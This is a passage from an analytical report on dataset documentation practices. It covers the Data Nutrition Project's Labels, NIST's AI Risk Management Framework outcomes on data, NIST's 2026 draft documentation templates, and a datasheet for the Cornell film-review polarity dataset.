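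Li and colleagues give an example of how Labels could help a developer choose between datasets. ISIC 2020, an earlier dataset from the same international skin imaging collaboration, holds over 30,000 pictures taken through a dermatoscope, the magnifying instrument that dermatologists use. A model for dermatologists should probably be trained on those pictures, while a model for photographs that patients send in would do better with SLICE-3D. With both Labels in the same format, a developer can see the difference without opening either dataset.

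No one has shown that Labels change which datasets developers choose. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of Labels on the choice of dataset and on the performance of models "remains underexplored". Their paper does show that experts can produce a sensible Label with the project's help, but the case was favourable because two of the paper's authors belong to the project and another leads the AI working group of the imaging collaboration.

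### Few Labels, mostly from the project itself

The Data Nutrition Project does not state on its website how many datasets have Labels. Published accounts name about seven: Dollars for Docs, The Atlantic's COVID Tracking Project, the New York housing data, three skin image collections and LAION-5B, a very large set of images and captions from the web.

Project members worked on most of these with the datasets' owners or outside specialists. JustFix.nyc, a housing organisation, helped with the New York data, and staff of the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre worked on the skin images. The project also lists a collaboration with Microsoft Research on ASL Citizen, a collection of sign language videos, although the documentation on Microsoft's page for that dataset follows the questions of a datasheet.

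Harvard Kennedy School's *Dataset Nutrition Label* mentions plans for 10 to 20 new Labels for popular Harvard datasets and for a certification scheme with AI Global and the World Economic Forum. Stanford CCSRE's *Building "Dataset Nutrition Labels" for common race and ethnicity datasets* describes a 2023 fellowship for Chmielinski to label widely used data on race. It is unclear how many of these Labels were made, but even the highest plausible count would be a tiny fraction of the millions of public datasets that the Harvard case study mentions.

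Lack of money is one likely reason. According to Intellispect's *Data Nutrition Project Inc*, the organisation had revenue of about $134,500 in 2023, which would not pay for many experts to examine datasets one at a time. The project was still active in 2025. Civic Tech Field Guide's *The Data Nutrition Project* (2022) listed it as active in an April 2025 update, and the paper on SLICE-3D appeared that November. It is unclear whether the project did any further work on the Label in 2026.

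### How much it resembles a food label

The comparison with food labels has helped to spread the idea, and US officials have used it to explain a rule on health software. But a food label depends on standards and law as well as its layout. It reports standard quantities, so shoppers can compare the salt in a soup with the salt in a cereal, and it compares many of these quantities with official reference values. A US manufacturer that prints false figures breaks the law.

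The Label has at most the first of these features. The 2018 prototype included measurements that would mean the same for any table, such as the share of cells missing, though a label's author could leave out every module except the metadata. The later versions standardise the questions, but most of the answers are in the maker's own words. The Label also lacks reference values. Nobody has set one for dermatology images, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since the right number of patients with dark skin depends on whom the model is for. The census played a similar role in the ground truth module, but Holland and colleagues chose it themselves. The Label has no penalties, only the project's own approval.

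Chmielinski offers a closer comparison, to the warnings on food that contains gluten or allergens. Peanuts are harmless to most people and dangerous to a few, just as skin tones missing from a dataset matter much more for some uses than for others. However, the law specifies which allergens food companies must declare, while the maker of a Label decides which alerts to write.

Besides the surveys of shoppers, Holland and colleagues cite a research review that found a generally positive effect and a critic who doubted that the benefits justified the cost. Most of this research is about shoppers rather than food manufacturers. This weakens the argument about datasets, because Labels are also meant to encourage creators to publish better data.

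The best evidence in "The Dataset Nutrition Label" comes from a study of website privacy policies. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft redesigned the policies to look like the nutrition labels on food and tested them against other formats. People found information faster and more accurately with the label, and enjoyed reading it more. The study tested what readers could do, whereas the food surveys relied on what shoppers remembered doing. The results support using a standard layout, but finding a fact in a privacy policy is easier than judging whether a dataset suits a medical model.

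Newer research on food labels supports the project's move away from numbers. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a front-of-package box that would rate the levels of certain nutrients as low, medium or high, next to a percentage of the daily value. *Efficacy of front of package nutrient labels designed for mandatory implementation* (2026) reports an online randomised trial of this design and several others. Every design improved understanding compared with no label. Those that only highlighted what a food was high in did better than the FDA's on speed and behavioural measures. Earlier studies also found that words worked better than figures, for both understanding and purchases.

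The alerts resemble those warnings, so the result is encouraging. Still, one word can be enough for a shopper deciding whether to put a packet back on the shelf, while a developer who reads that a dataset has too few malignant lesions will want to know how many there are, and may be able to correct for the shortage. The best Label for developers probably needs a warning on the front, followed by the detailed numbers. Li and colleagues mention work on bringing charts back.

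### Changing data, closed data and false reassurance

Chmielinski and colleagues acknowledge several limits, including that a Label can go out of date when the dataset changes. Each Label carries a date for this reason. They say much of the content stays valid as long as the dataset's uses and structure remain the same. This is a little optimistic, because a state health department could change its definition of a COVID case without adding a column, and the old alerts would then describe data that used the previous definition.

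Proprietary data are another difficulty, because the project has to see a dataset to label it. It now offers to build "certified" Labels for companies for a fee. These Labels give outsiders some information about data they will never see, but the company that wants a good Label is paying the project, and readers cannot check the Label against the data.

Unforeseen uses are a problem for any documentation, and the Label adds a risk because its alerts depend on the use selected. A use that nobody anticipated has no alerts. The FAQ advises people whose use isn't listed to consult an expert, but a developer in a hurry may instead pick the nearest listed use and assume that its alerts cover everything.

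Chmielinski and colleagues also worried that someone might use a Label to "ethics-wash" a dataset, making bad data look respectable. They wrote that this was impossible with the second version but might become possible later. The Label Maker increases the risk because it lets people outside the project write drafts. The main safeguard is the project's approval, and in 2024 the project said on its website that it was still refining the process for validating Labels.

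Expert review also makes Labels slow and expensive to produce. Li and colleagues warn that it may not be feasible for many datasets, and that different reviewers may reach different judgements. The project team met the same difficulty in 2023, when the United Nations' Centre for Humanitarian Data asked it to devise quality measures for an exchange where aid organisations share data. The team said the most common challenge in such work was the tension between usefulness and scale. Scores are easy to automate but can oversimplify, and the more informative descriptions need specialists to write them.

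The project designed a score for the exchange that counted how much information the supplier had provided, without grading what the information revealed. Software could do most of the counting. But a dataset with serious, fully documented flaws would score higher than a sound one with a blank form, so a reader who mistook the score for a quality rating would choose the worse dataset. The project also warned that some measures could discourage organisations from being candid about their data or from sharing them.

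## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework: documentation as part of managing risk

While a datasheet or a Label describes one dataset, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework starts with the organisation that builds or uses an AI system. NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, calibrates instruments, sells reference materials and writes technical guidance, but it does not regulate AI companies and cannot fine them.

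NIST released the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* on 26 January 2023, after three workshops and two public drafts. Congress had called for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, but using it is voluntary. The framework defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. Each organisation decides how much risk to accept, within the law and the rules of its sector.

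### Four functions and 72 outcomes

The framework's central chapter, *AI RMF Core* (2023), divides risk management into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Suppose a company wants to sell software that shortlists job applicants. Under Govern, it decides who answers for the software and which policies staff must follow. Under Map, it works out what the software is for, whom it could affect and where the data come from, and then makes an initial decision on whether to go ahead. Under Measure, it tests the software before release and regularly afterwards. Under Manage, it decides whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each risk. NIST expects most organisations to begin with Govern and then Map, but it allows any order and wants them to keep repeating the work.

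The functions break down into 72 numbered outcomes, and about half of them require the organisation to document something. Each outcome describes what should be true once the work is done. Measure 2.1, for example, reads "Test sets, metrics, and details about the tools used during TEVV are documented" (TEVV is testing, evaluation, verification and validation). It doesn't specify a format, so a datasheet, a spreadsheet or a page in an engineer's notebook would each satisfy part of it.

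This freedom makes gaps harder to see, because readers have no set list of entries to check a record against. With a datasheet, a reader who knows the questions can spot one that the creator skipped, as with consent in the German Commons. NIST also says that its suggested actions are not a checklist, and it lets organisations choose which outcomes to work on based on their needs and resources.

### The outcomes that bear on datasets

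Nearly all the outcomes concern an AI system or the organisation behind it, so achieving them is mainly the job of the dataset's consumer. But the consumer often needs facts that only the creator has. The table shows what a creator would have to write down to make each outcome achievable.

| Outcome | What the organisation should have | What the dataset's creator would write down |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 6.1 | Policies on risks from third parties, including infringement of their rights | Who owns the material, and what the licence allows |
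| Map 2.3 | A record of the scientific reasoning behind data collection, data selection and testing | How and when collection took place, whom the data represent, which tasks they suit and what each annotation measures |
| Map 4.1 | A documented way of finding legal and technical risks in each component, including third-party data | The source of each part of the dataset, the permission for using it and any known complaints |
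| Measure 2.1 | A record of test sets, metrics and tools | Which instances are for testing, how the creator chose them and whether any also appear in the training data |
| Measure 2.2 | Evaluations that protect human subjects and represent the relevant population | Any ethical review, the recruitment method and how participants differ from that population |
| Measure 2.5 | Evidence that the system is valid and reliable, with the limits of that evidence | The places, dates and equipment behind the data, and conditions they do not cover |
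| Measure 2.10 | An examination of privacy risk | Which values could identify someone or reveal sensitive facts, and what the creator removed |
| Measure 2.11 | An evaluation of fairness and bias, with results | The size of each relevant group and how the creator decided who belonged to it |
| Manage 3.1 | Regular monitoring of third-party resources | The version, a list of corrections and an address for reporting faults |

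Map 2.3 comes closest to the subject of a datasheet. It also covers "construct validation", which means checking that a measurement captures what it is supposed to. A dataset can fail this check even if it is complete and free of errors. For example, the shortlisting company may want to predict who would do a job well, but its data probably show whom managers hired.

Map 4.1 matters most to organisations that download their data. NIST notes that third-party data can speed up development but make risk harder to measure, because the supplier may judge risk differently or not disclose its methods. A developer who applied Map 4.1 to BookCorpus would have had to ask who owned the books, and might have found the notices against redistribution years before Bandy and Vincent did. Govern 6.2 adds a backup plan in case high-risk third-party data fails. For a model trained on contested books, the plan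 would include what to do if the owners forced the dataset's withdrawal.

Measure 2.11 is hard to apply when a dataset lacks the relevant annotations, such as skin tone in SLICE-3D. Measure 1.1 helps a little, since under it organisations document the risks that they will not or cannot measure. One sentence saying that a company has not tested performance across skin tones, and why, would be easy to write and valuable to a hospital. But a company could also easily use that sentence to avoid collecting the annotations.

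### What the Playbook adds

NIST publishes a companion website, the Playbook, with background, suggested actions, documentation questions and further reading for each outcome. Following it is also voluntary. *Map*, the Playbook's chapter on the Map function, notes in its background to Map 2.3 that people may choose data because it is easy to obtain rather than because it suits the task, and that reuse can separate data from the period and social setting it came from.

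The suggested actions are more specific than the outcome. Organisations should document the assumptions and techniques behind how they chose and prepared data, including any index used to represent something that can't be observed directly. NIST's examples are "hireability", "criminality" and "lendability". Organisations should also trace the history of their training and test data. They should record known limitations in how they collected, annotated and cleaned the data, including how they treated missing values.

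Seven documentation prompts follow, and at least four of them closely resemble questions in the datasheet. One, "Are there any known errors, sources of noise, or redundancies in the data?", is almost word for word the datasheet question that led Bandy and Vincent to the duplicates in BookCorpus. Others cover why the dataset was created, when and how the data was collected, and whether the people concerned knew about the collection. NIST lists *Datasheets for Datasets* as a resource under all three Map 2 outcomes and cites it under Map 1.1.

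The remaining prompts go beyond the datasheet. One is for the organisation to consider whether its training data still represent the conditions in which the system operates. A dataset's creator cannot answer that, because the answer depends on someone else's system and changes over time. NIST also suggests, in the Playbook's Measure chapter, that the organisation record what it has done to improve the quality and representativeness of its data.

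The prompts for Map 4.1 are weaker. NIST asks organisations that obtained data from a third party whether they assessed and managed the risks, which they can answer with just "yes". It does not list datasheets as a resource there, although they are especially useful to a company vetting somebody else's data. The suggested actions are better, and include making an inventory of third-party data and reading the contracts and terms of service. Under Map 4.2, NIST advises organisations to treat it as a sign of greater risk if a supplier hampers their examination of risk, which gives suppliers some reason to document their data.

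### Training data in the generative AI profile

NIST adapts the framework to particular technologies and sectors through supplements called profiles. In July 2024 it published a profile for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other material. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1) lists more than 200 suggested actions, arranged under the framework's outcomes.

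Several of these deal with the provenance of training data:

- Under Govern 1.2, developers set policies for documenting the origin and history of training data and of generated data.
- Under Map 4.1, they document their policies for curating training data, and check whether their use of proprietary or sensitive data is lawful.
- Under Measure 2.5, they verify the provenance of the data used for training and for testing.
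- Under Measure 2.9, they include provenance, quality and collection methods in their description of the model.

NIST qualifies the Govern action by saying that developers should balance transparency against the proprietary nature of their training methods. It does not say how much they should disclose, so a developer could describe its sources as "publicly available data" and withhold the details. Documented curation policies have the same weakness as parts of the German Commons datasheet, because they describe a procedure but not what remains in the data afterward.

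### One outcome, two records

Map 2.3 leaves a lot of room for interpretation. In an invented example, two companies are building software to shortlist job applicants for the same client, which has given both the same 50,000 old applications, each labelled "hired" or "not hired".

| Point in Map 2.3 | Company A's record | Company B's record |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Compares the client's data with two other sources and explains the choice | "The client supplied the data." |
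| Representativeness | Counts applicants by job, region, age and sex, and compares them with this year's applicants | "The data cover all applicants from 2019 to 2023." |
| Suitability | Rules out senior jobs, for which the client hired only 90 people | "The data are suitable for shortlisting." |
| Construct validation | Compares hiring decisions with appraisals a year later | "Hiring indicates a suitable applicant." |
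| Experimental design | Tests on a later year's applications, after removing people who had applied before | "We tested on a random fifth of the data." |

NIST sets no minimum for how thorough the reasoning must be. Company A could file the counts, the code that produced them, the appraisal results and a signed decision on senior jobs, which might take several weeks. Company B could write its memo in a few hours. Both would have identified and documented a consideration on every point, and neither would have written anything false.

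Company B's line on hiring is the most worrying because it states as fact the assumption that most needs checking. If the client's managers used to pass over good applicants with foreign names, the software will probably learn to do the same. Company A has at least looked for the problem, but its check covers only people the client hired, because there are no appraisals for those it rejected.

Some variation is reasonable, because a florist sorting its email should not have to keep the same records as a hospital, and the framework has to suit both. But these companies are selling the same product for the same use. If each tells the client that it follows the framework, the client won't learn how their documentation differs unless it asks for the files, which NIST does not require anyone to publish. A company that had skipped Map 2.3 entirely could make the same statement. The framework does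 not set a form for documentation, but NIST's 2026 draft templates for public documentation provide one.

### Who uses the framework

There is little good evidence on how organisations use the framework. NIST's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, links to examples of organisations that use the framework or build on it. These examples show that it can be used, but not how often it is. There seems to be no independent survey of which outcomes organisations meet or what they document about their data.

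The figures in circulation are of much lower quality. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, an anonymous web page, reports that 78% of large enterprises adopting AI cite the framework, but names no survey. Even if the number is right, a company can cite the framework in a policy without ever examining a dataset. A more informative survey would ask companies to produce what they had filed under Map 2.3 and count how many could.

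Vendors' accounts can be wrong about simpler matters. CallSphere's *NIST AI RMF 2.0 update* says that NIST published a draft version 2.0 on 8 April 2026, with guidance on AI agents. It also mistakenly places Washington DC in Illinois. NIST's overview lists no such draft. It does list a concept note, released on 7 April, for a future profile on AI in critical infrastructure, and this may be the source of the error about version 2.0.

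### The revision ordered in 2025

Version 1.0 was still current in early December 2026, but NIST has been rewriting it. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), released on 23 July, instructed the agency to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. In slides dated 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) listed a revised framework among its future work. A notice on the framework's web pages says a new version is in progress, and NIST was still telling readers this in August.

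NIST originally planned to update the Playbook often and to review readers' comments twice a year, but now says it will wait to do both until it has revised the framework.

The instruction need not change much of what the framework says about datasets. Its clearest targets are Govern 3, on diversity and inclusion in the workforce, and Map 1.2, on the demographic diversity of the people who establish a system's context. Map 2.3, Map 4.1 and the outcomes on test sets and privacy mention none of the subjects the instruction lists. Measure 2.11 doesn't either, but NIST is more likely to remove it, because evaluating "fairness and bias" could count as a matter of equity under a broad reading of the instruction. If NIST removed Measure 2.11, organisations following the framework would have less reason to ask a dataset's creator how many people from each group are in the data.

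## NIST's 2026 draft templates for public documentation

The AI Risk Management Framework lets organisations document their data in any form, but in July 2026 NIST proposed a set form. The draft, NIST AI 300-1 by Amironesei and Dunietz, contains a template for datasets, a template for models, rules for claiming to follow them, and advice on organising the work. It covers only documentation for the public, though companies can publish this documentation for datasets they keep private.

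Very little in the dataset template is required, and a one-line document can satisfy it. Creators who want more structure can use a longer version with 71 fields, four of which they must always fill in.

### From a NIST draft to an international standard

Standards bodies usually get interested experts to agree on a text, which can take a long time. People who advised NIST said that AI standards were needed quickly and required many kinds of expertise that standards committees often lack. In its Zero Drafts project, NIST tries to deal with both problems by collecting comments first and then giving a standards body a nearly complete text. According to slides by Dunietz, the pilot covers documentation and testing, two of the four topics NIST originally offered. NIST may return to the other two, terminology for AI systems and ways to reduce the risks of synthetic content.

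NIST plans to submit the documentation draft to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards. If INCITS/AI proposes it as a project, SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC, decides whether to accept it. Members can then change the text before they agree on a standard, and NIST does not expect to maintain its own version. In the *Extended Outline* (2025), its plan for the draft, NIST expected to have no more influence over the result than a typical contributor. It now expects to "contribute heavily", but still as one of many contributors.

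Comments on the draft closed on 16 September 2026. NIST had described the next revision as "possibly final", but by early December it did not appear to have published that revision or the comments, or to have submitted anything to INCITS/AI. Late comments may still inform NIST's contributions to the standards process, according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026).

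Amironesei and Dunietz have yet to write the revision's introduction and bibliography, and are still considering whether to add an example of machine-readable documentation and a comparison with other ISO/IEC standards. The terminology could also change. NIST (2026) used the term "Super Intelligence (SI)" instead of "AI" in a November draft on attacks against AI systems. If NIST did the same in this revision, the text would no longer match the ISO/IEC vocabulary that Amironesei and Dunietz chose to ease its entry into the international standards system.

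### Seven fields, one of them compulsory

The base template for datasets has only root fields, the top-level entries.

| Root field | What the creator describes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Enough to tell whether a given dataset is the one documented | Required |
| Intended use | The applications that the creator designed it for | Optional |
| Usage rights and restrictions | The terms on which others may use, share or change it | Optional |
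| Composition and provenance | What it contains and how the creator built it | Recommended |
| Evaluation | Evidence of its quality and fitness for use | Optional |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Who looks after it following release, and how | Optional |
| Dataset governance | The policies and practices that the organisation followed | Recommended |

Creators should usually fill in a recommended field, but they can leave it out and still claim conformity. They can answer with free text, structured values such as dates, or a link to another document. They can also add their own root fields.

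A document conforms to the base template if it meets three conditions:

- It includes every required field, with something in it.
- Each field contains information that fits its description, and nothing irrelevant to it.
- Any information that fits a field's description appears in that field, or the field refers to it.

Suppose a botanical society publishes this as its entire documentation: "Identifying descriptors: Garden Flowers, version 2.1, Example Botanical Society, 3 March 2026". If that is enough to identify the dataset, the document conforms. A consumer would know which dataset it refers to, but not how many photographs it contains, who took them or whether anyone may use them.

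If the society adds that there are 4,000 photographs, it also needs to use the composition field, because the number describes what the dataset contains. If it mentions a licence, it needs to use the field on usage rights. The rules therefore determine which field each piece of information goes in, but have little effect on how much information the society gives.

A datasheet that answers all 50 questions in "Datasheets for Datasets" would probably not conform to NIST's template, because its answers on licences come under "Distribution" and it has no field called "Usage rights and restrictions". Its creator would have to add the missing fields, even if each one only pointed to answers elsewhere. This strictness is useful because a person or a program can find the licence at once if it is in the same place in every document, and a missing field means that the document has no licence information.

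Amironesei and Dunietz recommend accuracy but do not make it a separate requirement. A false version number might break the rules by failing to identify the dataset, but an overly flattering account of the dataset's quality would be harder to challenge. They do not set up a system for checking documents, so anyone who wanted to certify the documents would have to create one.

### What the default profile adds

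A profile adapts the base template to a particular use. Amironesei and Dunietz supply a default profile for datasets, which adds 64 subfields to the seven root fields. Creators must always provide identifying descriptors, a brief description of the dataset, a version number for the documentation itself, and at least some information under composition and provenance.

The separate version number is useful because documentation can change while the dataset stays the same. For example, if Bandy and Vincent corrected the arithmetic in their datasheet for BookCorpus, readers would need to know which version of the datasheet they had.

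The composition field is required, but none of its 22 subfields is compulsory for every dataset, so "Text collected from public websites" might be enough to complete it.

Other requirements apply only in certain circumstances.

| When this is true | The creator must provide |
|---|---|
| People outside the organisation can access the dataset | A version identifier and release date |
| They can access it under specific terms | The licence, including any prohibited uses or combinations with other data |
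| The terms of use require attribution | The notice that users must include |
| The organisation has planned to stop supporting or circulating it, or has already stopped | The date |
| The creator knows that it contains personally identifiable information | A description of that information |
| The data describe events in a specific period | The period, which can be approximate or "unknown" |
| The dataset has at least one defined task or use | Methods and results of tests of its quality and suitability |
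| Someone has publicly documented harm and traced it to this dataset or a similar one | An analysis of risks and impacts |

Creators have to disclose personal information only if they know their data contains it, so a team that never checks for home addresses may have nothing to report. This hardly matters for a large web crawl, since its creators could not plausibly claim to be unaware that it contained personal information. It matters more for a collection of product photographs in which a few show letters with names and addresses.

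The requirement for datasets with a defined task is the most demanding. The tests should check whether the data's distribution is adequate, so the creators of a face benchmark would have to consider whom it represents. They might still overlook skin type, but they could not omit the field. However, the profile only recommends that creators name the task, so a reader who finds neither a task nor test results cannot tell whether the creator broke the rule or had no task in mind.

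It is also unclear whether "We did no tests" would be an acceptable answer. The profile explicitly lets creators write that they did no annotation, but has no similar option for testing.

The condition on harm has a different weakness. The first dataset of a new and risky kind would not meet it, because nobody would have documented the damage yet. Amironesei and Dunietz also do not define "similar", and a creator of face data could argue that even Gender Shades did not trace the errors it found to any training set. Creators who do provide a risk analysis should cover whether the data might contain illegal material, such as child sexual abuse images, and describe the risks that remain.

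Several facts that a consumer would want are optional, including the sampling method, the funding source and the uses for which the dataset is unsuitable. The licence field must list legally prohibited uses, so a creator has to disclose a ban on commercial use, but does not have to disclose that the data are unsuitable for diagnosing rare diseases. That unsuitability might count as a limitation, but the profile only recommends disclosing limitations that the creator knows of and that are not obvious.

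The profile also contains at least two drafting errors. Two fields, one under composition and one under governance, have the same description of consent procedures. The first is recommended if the collection required informed consent, and the second is always optional. A creator who describes consent would have to fill in both or make one refer to the other. The profile also recommends an annotation field inside an optional field on data enhancement, although Amironesei and Dunietz say that a field must have at least as strong a status as anything inside it. NIST can easily correct these errors, but until it does, two careful creators could interpret the profile differently.

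### Profiles can add requirements but not remove them

Anyone can write a profile, which can add fields, specify a format for dates, or raise a field from optional to recommended or required. For example, a group of hospitals might require a privacy policy for medical datasets, while astronomers might leave it optional for pictures of galaxies. A profile cannot lower a field's status or contradict the base template, so a document that conforms to any profile also conforms to the base template.

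Making a root field compulsory means only that it must contain something. If the hospitals want to see the privacy policy, they have to make that subfield compulsory by name. They can also require it conditionally, so that creators may omit the whole usage rights section but must include the privacy policy if they fill that section in.

New profiles have to respect the base template but not the default profile, so the protection against looser profiles is limited. A company that doesn't want to report test results, as the default profile requires, can write a profile without that requirement and truthfully claim to conform to its own profile. Amironesei and Dunietz limit the confusion by requiring every claim of conformity to name the base template or a specific profile. A customer needs to read the one named to know what the claim covers before relying on it.

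Profiles can also require creators to leave information out, so a stricter profile doesn't necessarily mean more disclosure. Leaving information out is sensible for details that could identify a patient, but a trade association could also use a profile to tell its members not to name their data sources.

A certification scheme can treat a profile's recommendations as requirements, and a customer can require a demanding profile in a contract. A hospital buying software could require the vendor to disclose the sampling method, patient numbers by skin tone and every known unsuitable use. This may be the most promising use of the draft, because the base template guarantees consumers almost nothing but gives those with bargaining power a common set of headings to build on.

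### Training data in a model's documentation

The draft also links datasets to the models trained on them. Under the default profile for models, developers should list each training dataset, with a separate entry for each way they used it. If they trained in several stages, they should say which stage each dataset was for. If a dataset already has documentation, they should link to it and describe only the changes they made to the dataset. If BookCorpus had been documented this way, everyone who trained a model on it could have linked to that document instead of describing the books again.

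Developers can follow the templates and still reveal very little about their data. The section on training is only recommended, so a model's documentation can conform without mentioning any data. Developers who do describe a dataset must use the default dataset profile, but they may relax its requirements if the information is unavailable or they "cannot" reveal it. Amironesei and Dunietz do not say who decides what a developer cannot reveal. They advise developers who keep a dataset secret to describe the characteristics that readers are likely to need, as far as the dataset provider's objectives allow.

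### Advice on organising the work

A document can conform without following the recommendations on process. These address a problem that no template can solve, which is that facts nobody writes down at the time may be impossible to recover later, as with BookCorpus. Amironesei and Dunietz advise organisations to start documenting at the design stage, by recording planned sources and collection methods, and to revise the record as the work proceeds. Teams can write partial internal records at milestones and combine them into a public document later.

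They also advise against giving the whole job to one person. For a set of flower photographs, the people who chose the gardens would describe the sampling, and whoever managed the annotators would record the instructions they were given. A "documentarian" would coordinate this work, ask questions and raise concerns, but would not be expected to know everything. In a small organisation, the documentarian could have other duties.

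Managers should set objectives for the documentation, provide time, money and staff, and reward the work through recognition, performance reviews and pay. Organisations should also get feedback from intended readers, who might notice that a passage is incomprehensible or that the document itself reveals someone's personal information.

This is sensible advice, but Amironesei and Dunietz do not estimate what it would cost or give examples of organisations that have followed it. A company with a compliance department could adopt most of it by changing existing procedures. Even continuous documentation may be a lot of work for two researchers releasing a dataset at the end of a project, though the draft allows organisations to adjust the process to their resources.

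Amironesei and Dunietz say organisations should publish documentation for people to read and documentation for software to process, in one file or two. The software-readable version would let someone search thousands of datasets for those with a suitable licence. Longer explanations can be free text if software can identify which field they belong to. But they do not specify a file format or standard field names, so one creator could call a field "license" and another "usage_rights", and a search program would have to be told that these mean the same thing.

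### How much to disclose

According to the draft, good documentation is "informative", giving readers what they need, and "judicious", including only what is relevant and suitable for the public. These aims often conflict. For example, telling developers that a skin image collection includes three patients with a rare disease from one small clinic would help them judge its coverage, but it might also help someone identify those patients.

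Amironesei and Dunietz advise organisations to consider what people consented to and to respect earlier agreements, but otherwise let each organisation decide the balance. They repeat the warning beside the default profile's field on composition and provenance, which is the only compulsory field about how the creator built the dataset. They also advise creators to omit proprietary information. A company could use this advice to justify withholding its list of sources, even from authors who want to know whether their books are on it.

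NIST's July 2026 draft improves the advice on disclosure by changing one phrase. In the 2025 outline, NIST recommended leaving out "legally compromising information", which a company that had trained on pirated books could have taken as advice not to disclose it. The July draft instead says "legally impermissible", which on a natural reading covers only information that the law forbids the company to publish, not information that might get it sued.

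The other trade-offs are about effort. A longer document takes more work to write and update, and may put off readers who are not experts. An organisation can publish separate versions for different audiences, but then it has to maintain them all. A clear structure with expandable details may take less work. Frequent updates improve accuracy but also add work.

### What changed after the 2025 outline

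The outline had six root fields for datasets. The July draft adds a governance field, which the outline had only for models. The suggested subfields for datasets increased from 51 to 64, and the new ones include incident reports, a list of changes since release and the period the data describe. NIST had offered the earlier subfields only as examples, but those in the default profile have a status, and creators can claim to conform to them.

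The more important change is in which fields NIST expects creators to complete. In the outline, NIST advised that "All fields in each template should be provided", which in standards language is a recommendation, and it was still asking which fields to make compulsory. It now requires identifying descriptors, recommends composition, provenance and the new governance field, and makes the other four optional. Intended use, for example, was recommended in the outline but is optional in the base template.

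Amironesei and Dunietz explain that the base template has to suit every kind of organisation and dataset, so they kept it flexible and put the detailed demands in profiles. That is reasonable if most creators adopt a good profile, but if most use the base template, the change will have weakened the guidance.

The draft also omits a dataset's "motivation for creation", which was part of the intended use field in the outline. Creators can still explain what the dataset is for, but no field covers why they made it, which can differ from its intended use. For example, a company might release a dataset for training translation software mainly to attract developers to its translation service.

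### Comments from civil society and business

The published comments concern the 2025 outline. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital rights group, objected most strongly to the exclusion of AI systems. A system includes the software around a model, such as the user interface and filters that block harmful answers. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, the CDT argued that many of the most significant risks come from how these parts interact. The CDT had found several research frameworks for documenting systems, and it wanted NIST to acknowledge that such documentation is important and commit to future work on it.

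NIST left systems out of the July draft because it considers methods for documenting them less mature. Amironesei and Dunietz refer to a "dearth of literature" on which to base a standard. They also have a practical objection to including only the filters sold with a model as a compromise. They would then need a principled reason to leave out other parts of the system, and they have not found one but invite suggestions.

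Both sides may be right about the literature, since several research proposals are not an agreed practice. But the CDT is right about risk. Even excellent documents for a dataset and a model would not show a customer how the finished product handles a dangerous request, because that may depend on a filter that neither document covers.

The July draft partly meets other requests from the CDT. The group had wanted NIST to distinguish data for initial training, later adjustment and testing, and the default model profile now has fields for this. It had also complained that governance received too little space. The CDT may be less satisfied with the lack of a timetable for updating documentation, and of a specific field for whether training and test data overlap, which can inflate a model's test results. Amironesei and Dunietz do not attribute any of the changes to particular comments.

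Business groups were more concerned with practicality and confidentiality. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) praised the outline's attention to different audiences but wanted the result to be "practical, scalable, and aligned with real-world needs". BSA (2025), a trade association for software companies, recommended tiers of documentation, stronger protection for proprietary information and a better fit with existing transparency efforts. The mostly optional base template, the profiles and the advice on judicious disclosure are steps toward meeting these requests.

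NIST reports strong indications from many interested parties, especially in industry, that common practices would save time and reduce the expertise needed to write and read documentation. NIST gives no figures. Consumers would probably benefit first, because they could compare datasets without learning a new format each time. Creators who already use their own format would first have to convert their documentation, and would save time only later, for example if their customers stopped sending different questionnaires.

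Partnership on AI's *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST* sets out requests for plain language, completed example templates and trials outside the technology sector. The July draft has no completed example, though Amironesei and Dunietz ask readers whether to include one and invite organisations to try the templates. An example would help a great deal with the default profile, which has separate fields for "data analysis", "data validation" and "data quality control". A creator who has removed 200 duplicate photographs could reasonably wonder which to use.

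## One dataset documented in all three formats

NIST's draft has no completed example, but Gebru and colleagues published a completed datasheet alongside their final list of questions. It describes the polarity dataset, a collection of film reviews that Bo Pang and Lillian Lee of Cornell University first released in 2002 for research on software that distinguishes favourable writing from unfavourable. Putting the same facts into a Label and a document under NIST's default profile shows what each format emphasises and omits.

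### The datasheet

The reviews come from rec.arts.movies.reviews, an internet newsgroup (a kind of public message board). Version 2.0 of the dataset has 2,000 of them, each annotated "positive" or "negative". A program assigned the annotations without anyone reading the reviews. It looked for the reviewer's own star rating, converted it into an annotation and deleted the rating from the text so that a model couldn't use it to predict the annotation.

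On a five-star scale, reviews with four or more stars counted as positive and those with two or fewer as negative. On a four-star scale, the limits were three or more and one or fewer. The program discarded reviews with ratings in between.

Gebru and colleagues mention that the program occasionally missed half stars, which affected the negative reviews. A review with two and a half stars out of five belonged in the discarded middle, but the program read it as two stars and kept it as negative, so some of the negative reviews are lukewarm. The positive reviews are unaffected, because the program read three and a half stars as three and would have discarded the review at either rating.

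Pang and Lee kept at most 40 reviews by any one author, 20 positive and 20 negative, so that a few prolific reviewers would not dominate. The datasheet is less clear about the rest of the selection, describing the sample as meant to be random in one answer and as "arbitrary" in another. Nobody tested whether the sample was representative.

The raw files contain the reviewers' names and email addresses, which the processed version leaves out. Nobody told the reviewers that their posts would become research data or asked for their consent. Gebru and colleagues consider the risk of harm minimal because the posts were already public. They advise against using models trained on the data for important decisions about people without further checks, since these models may not work on writing other than film reviews.

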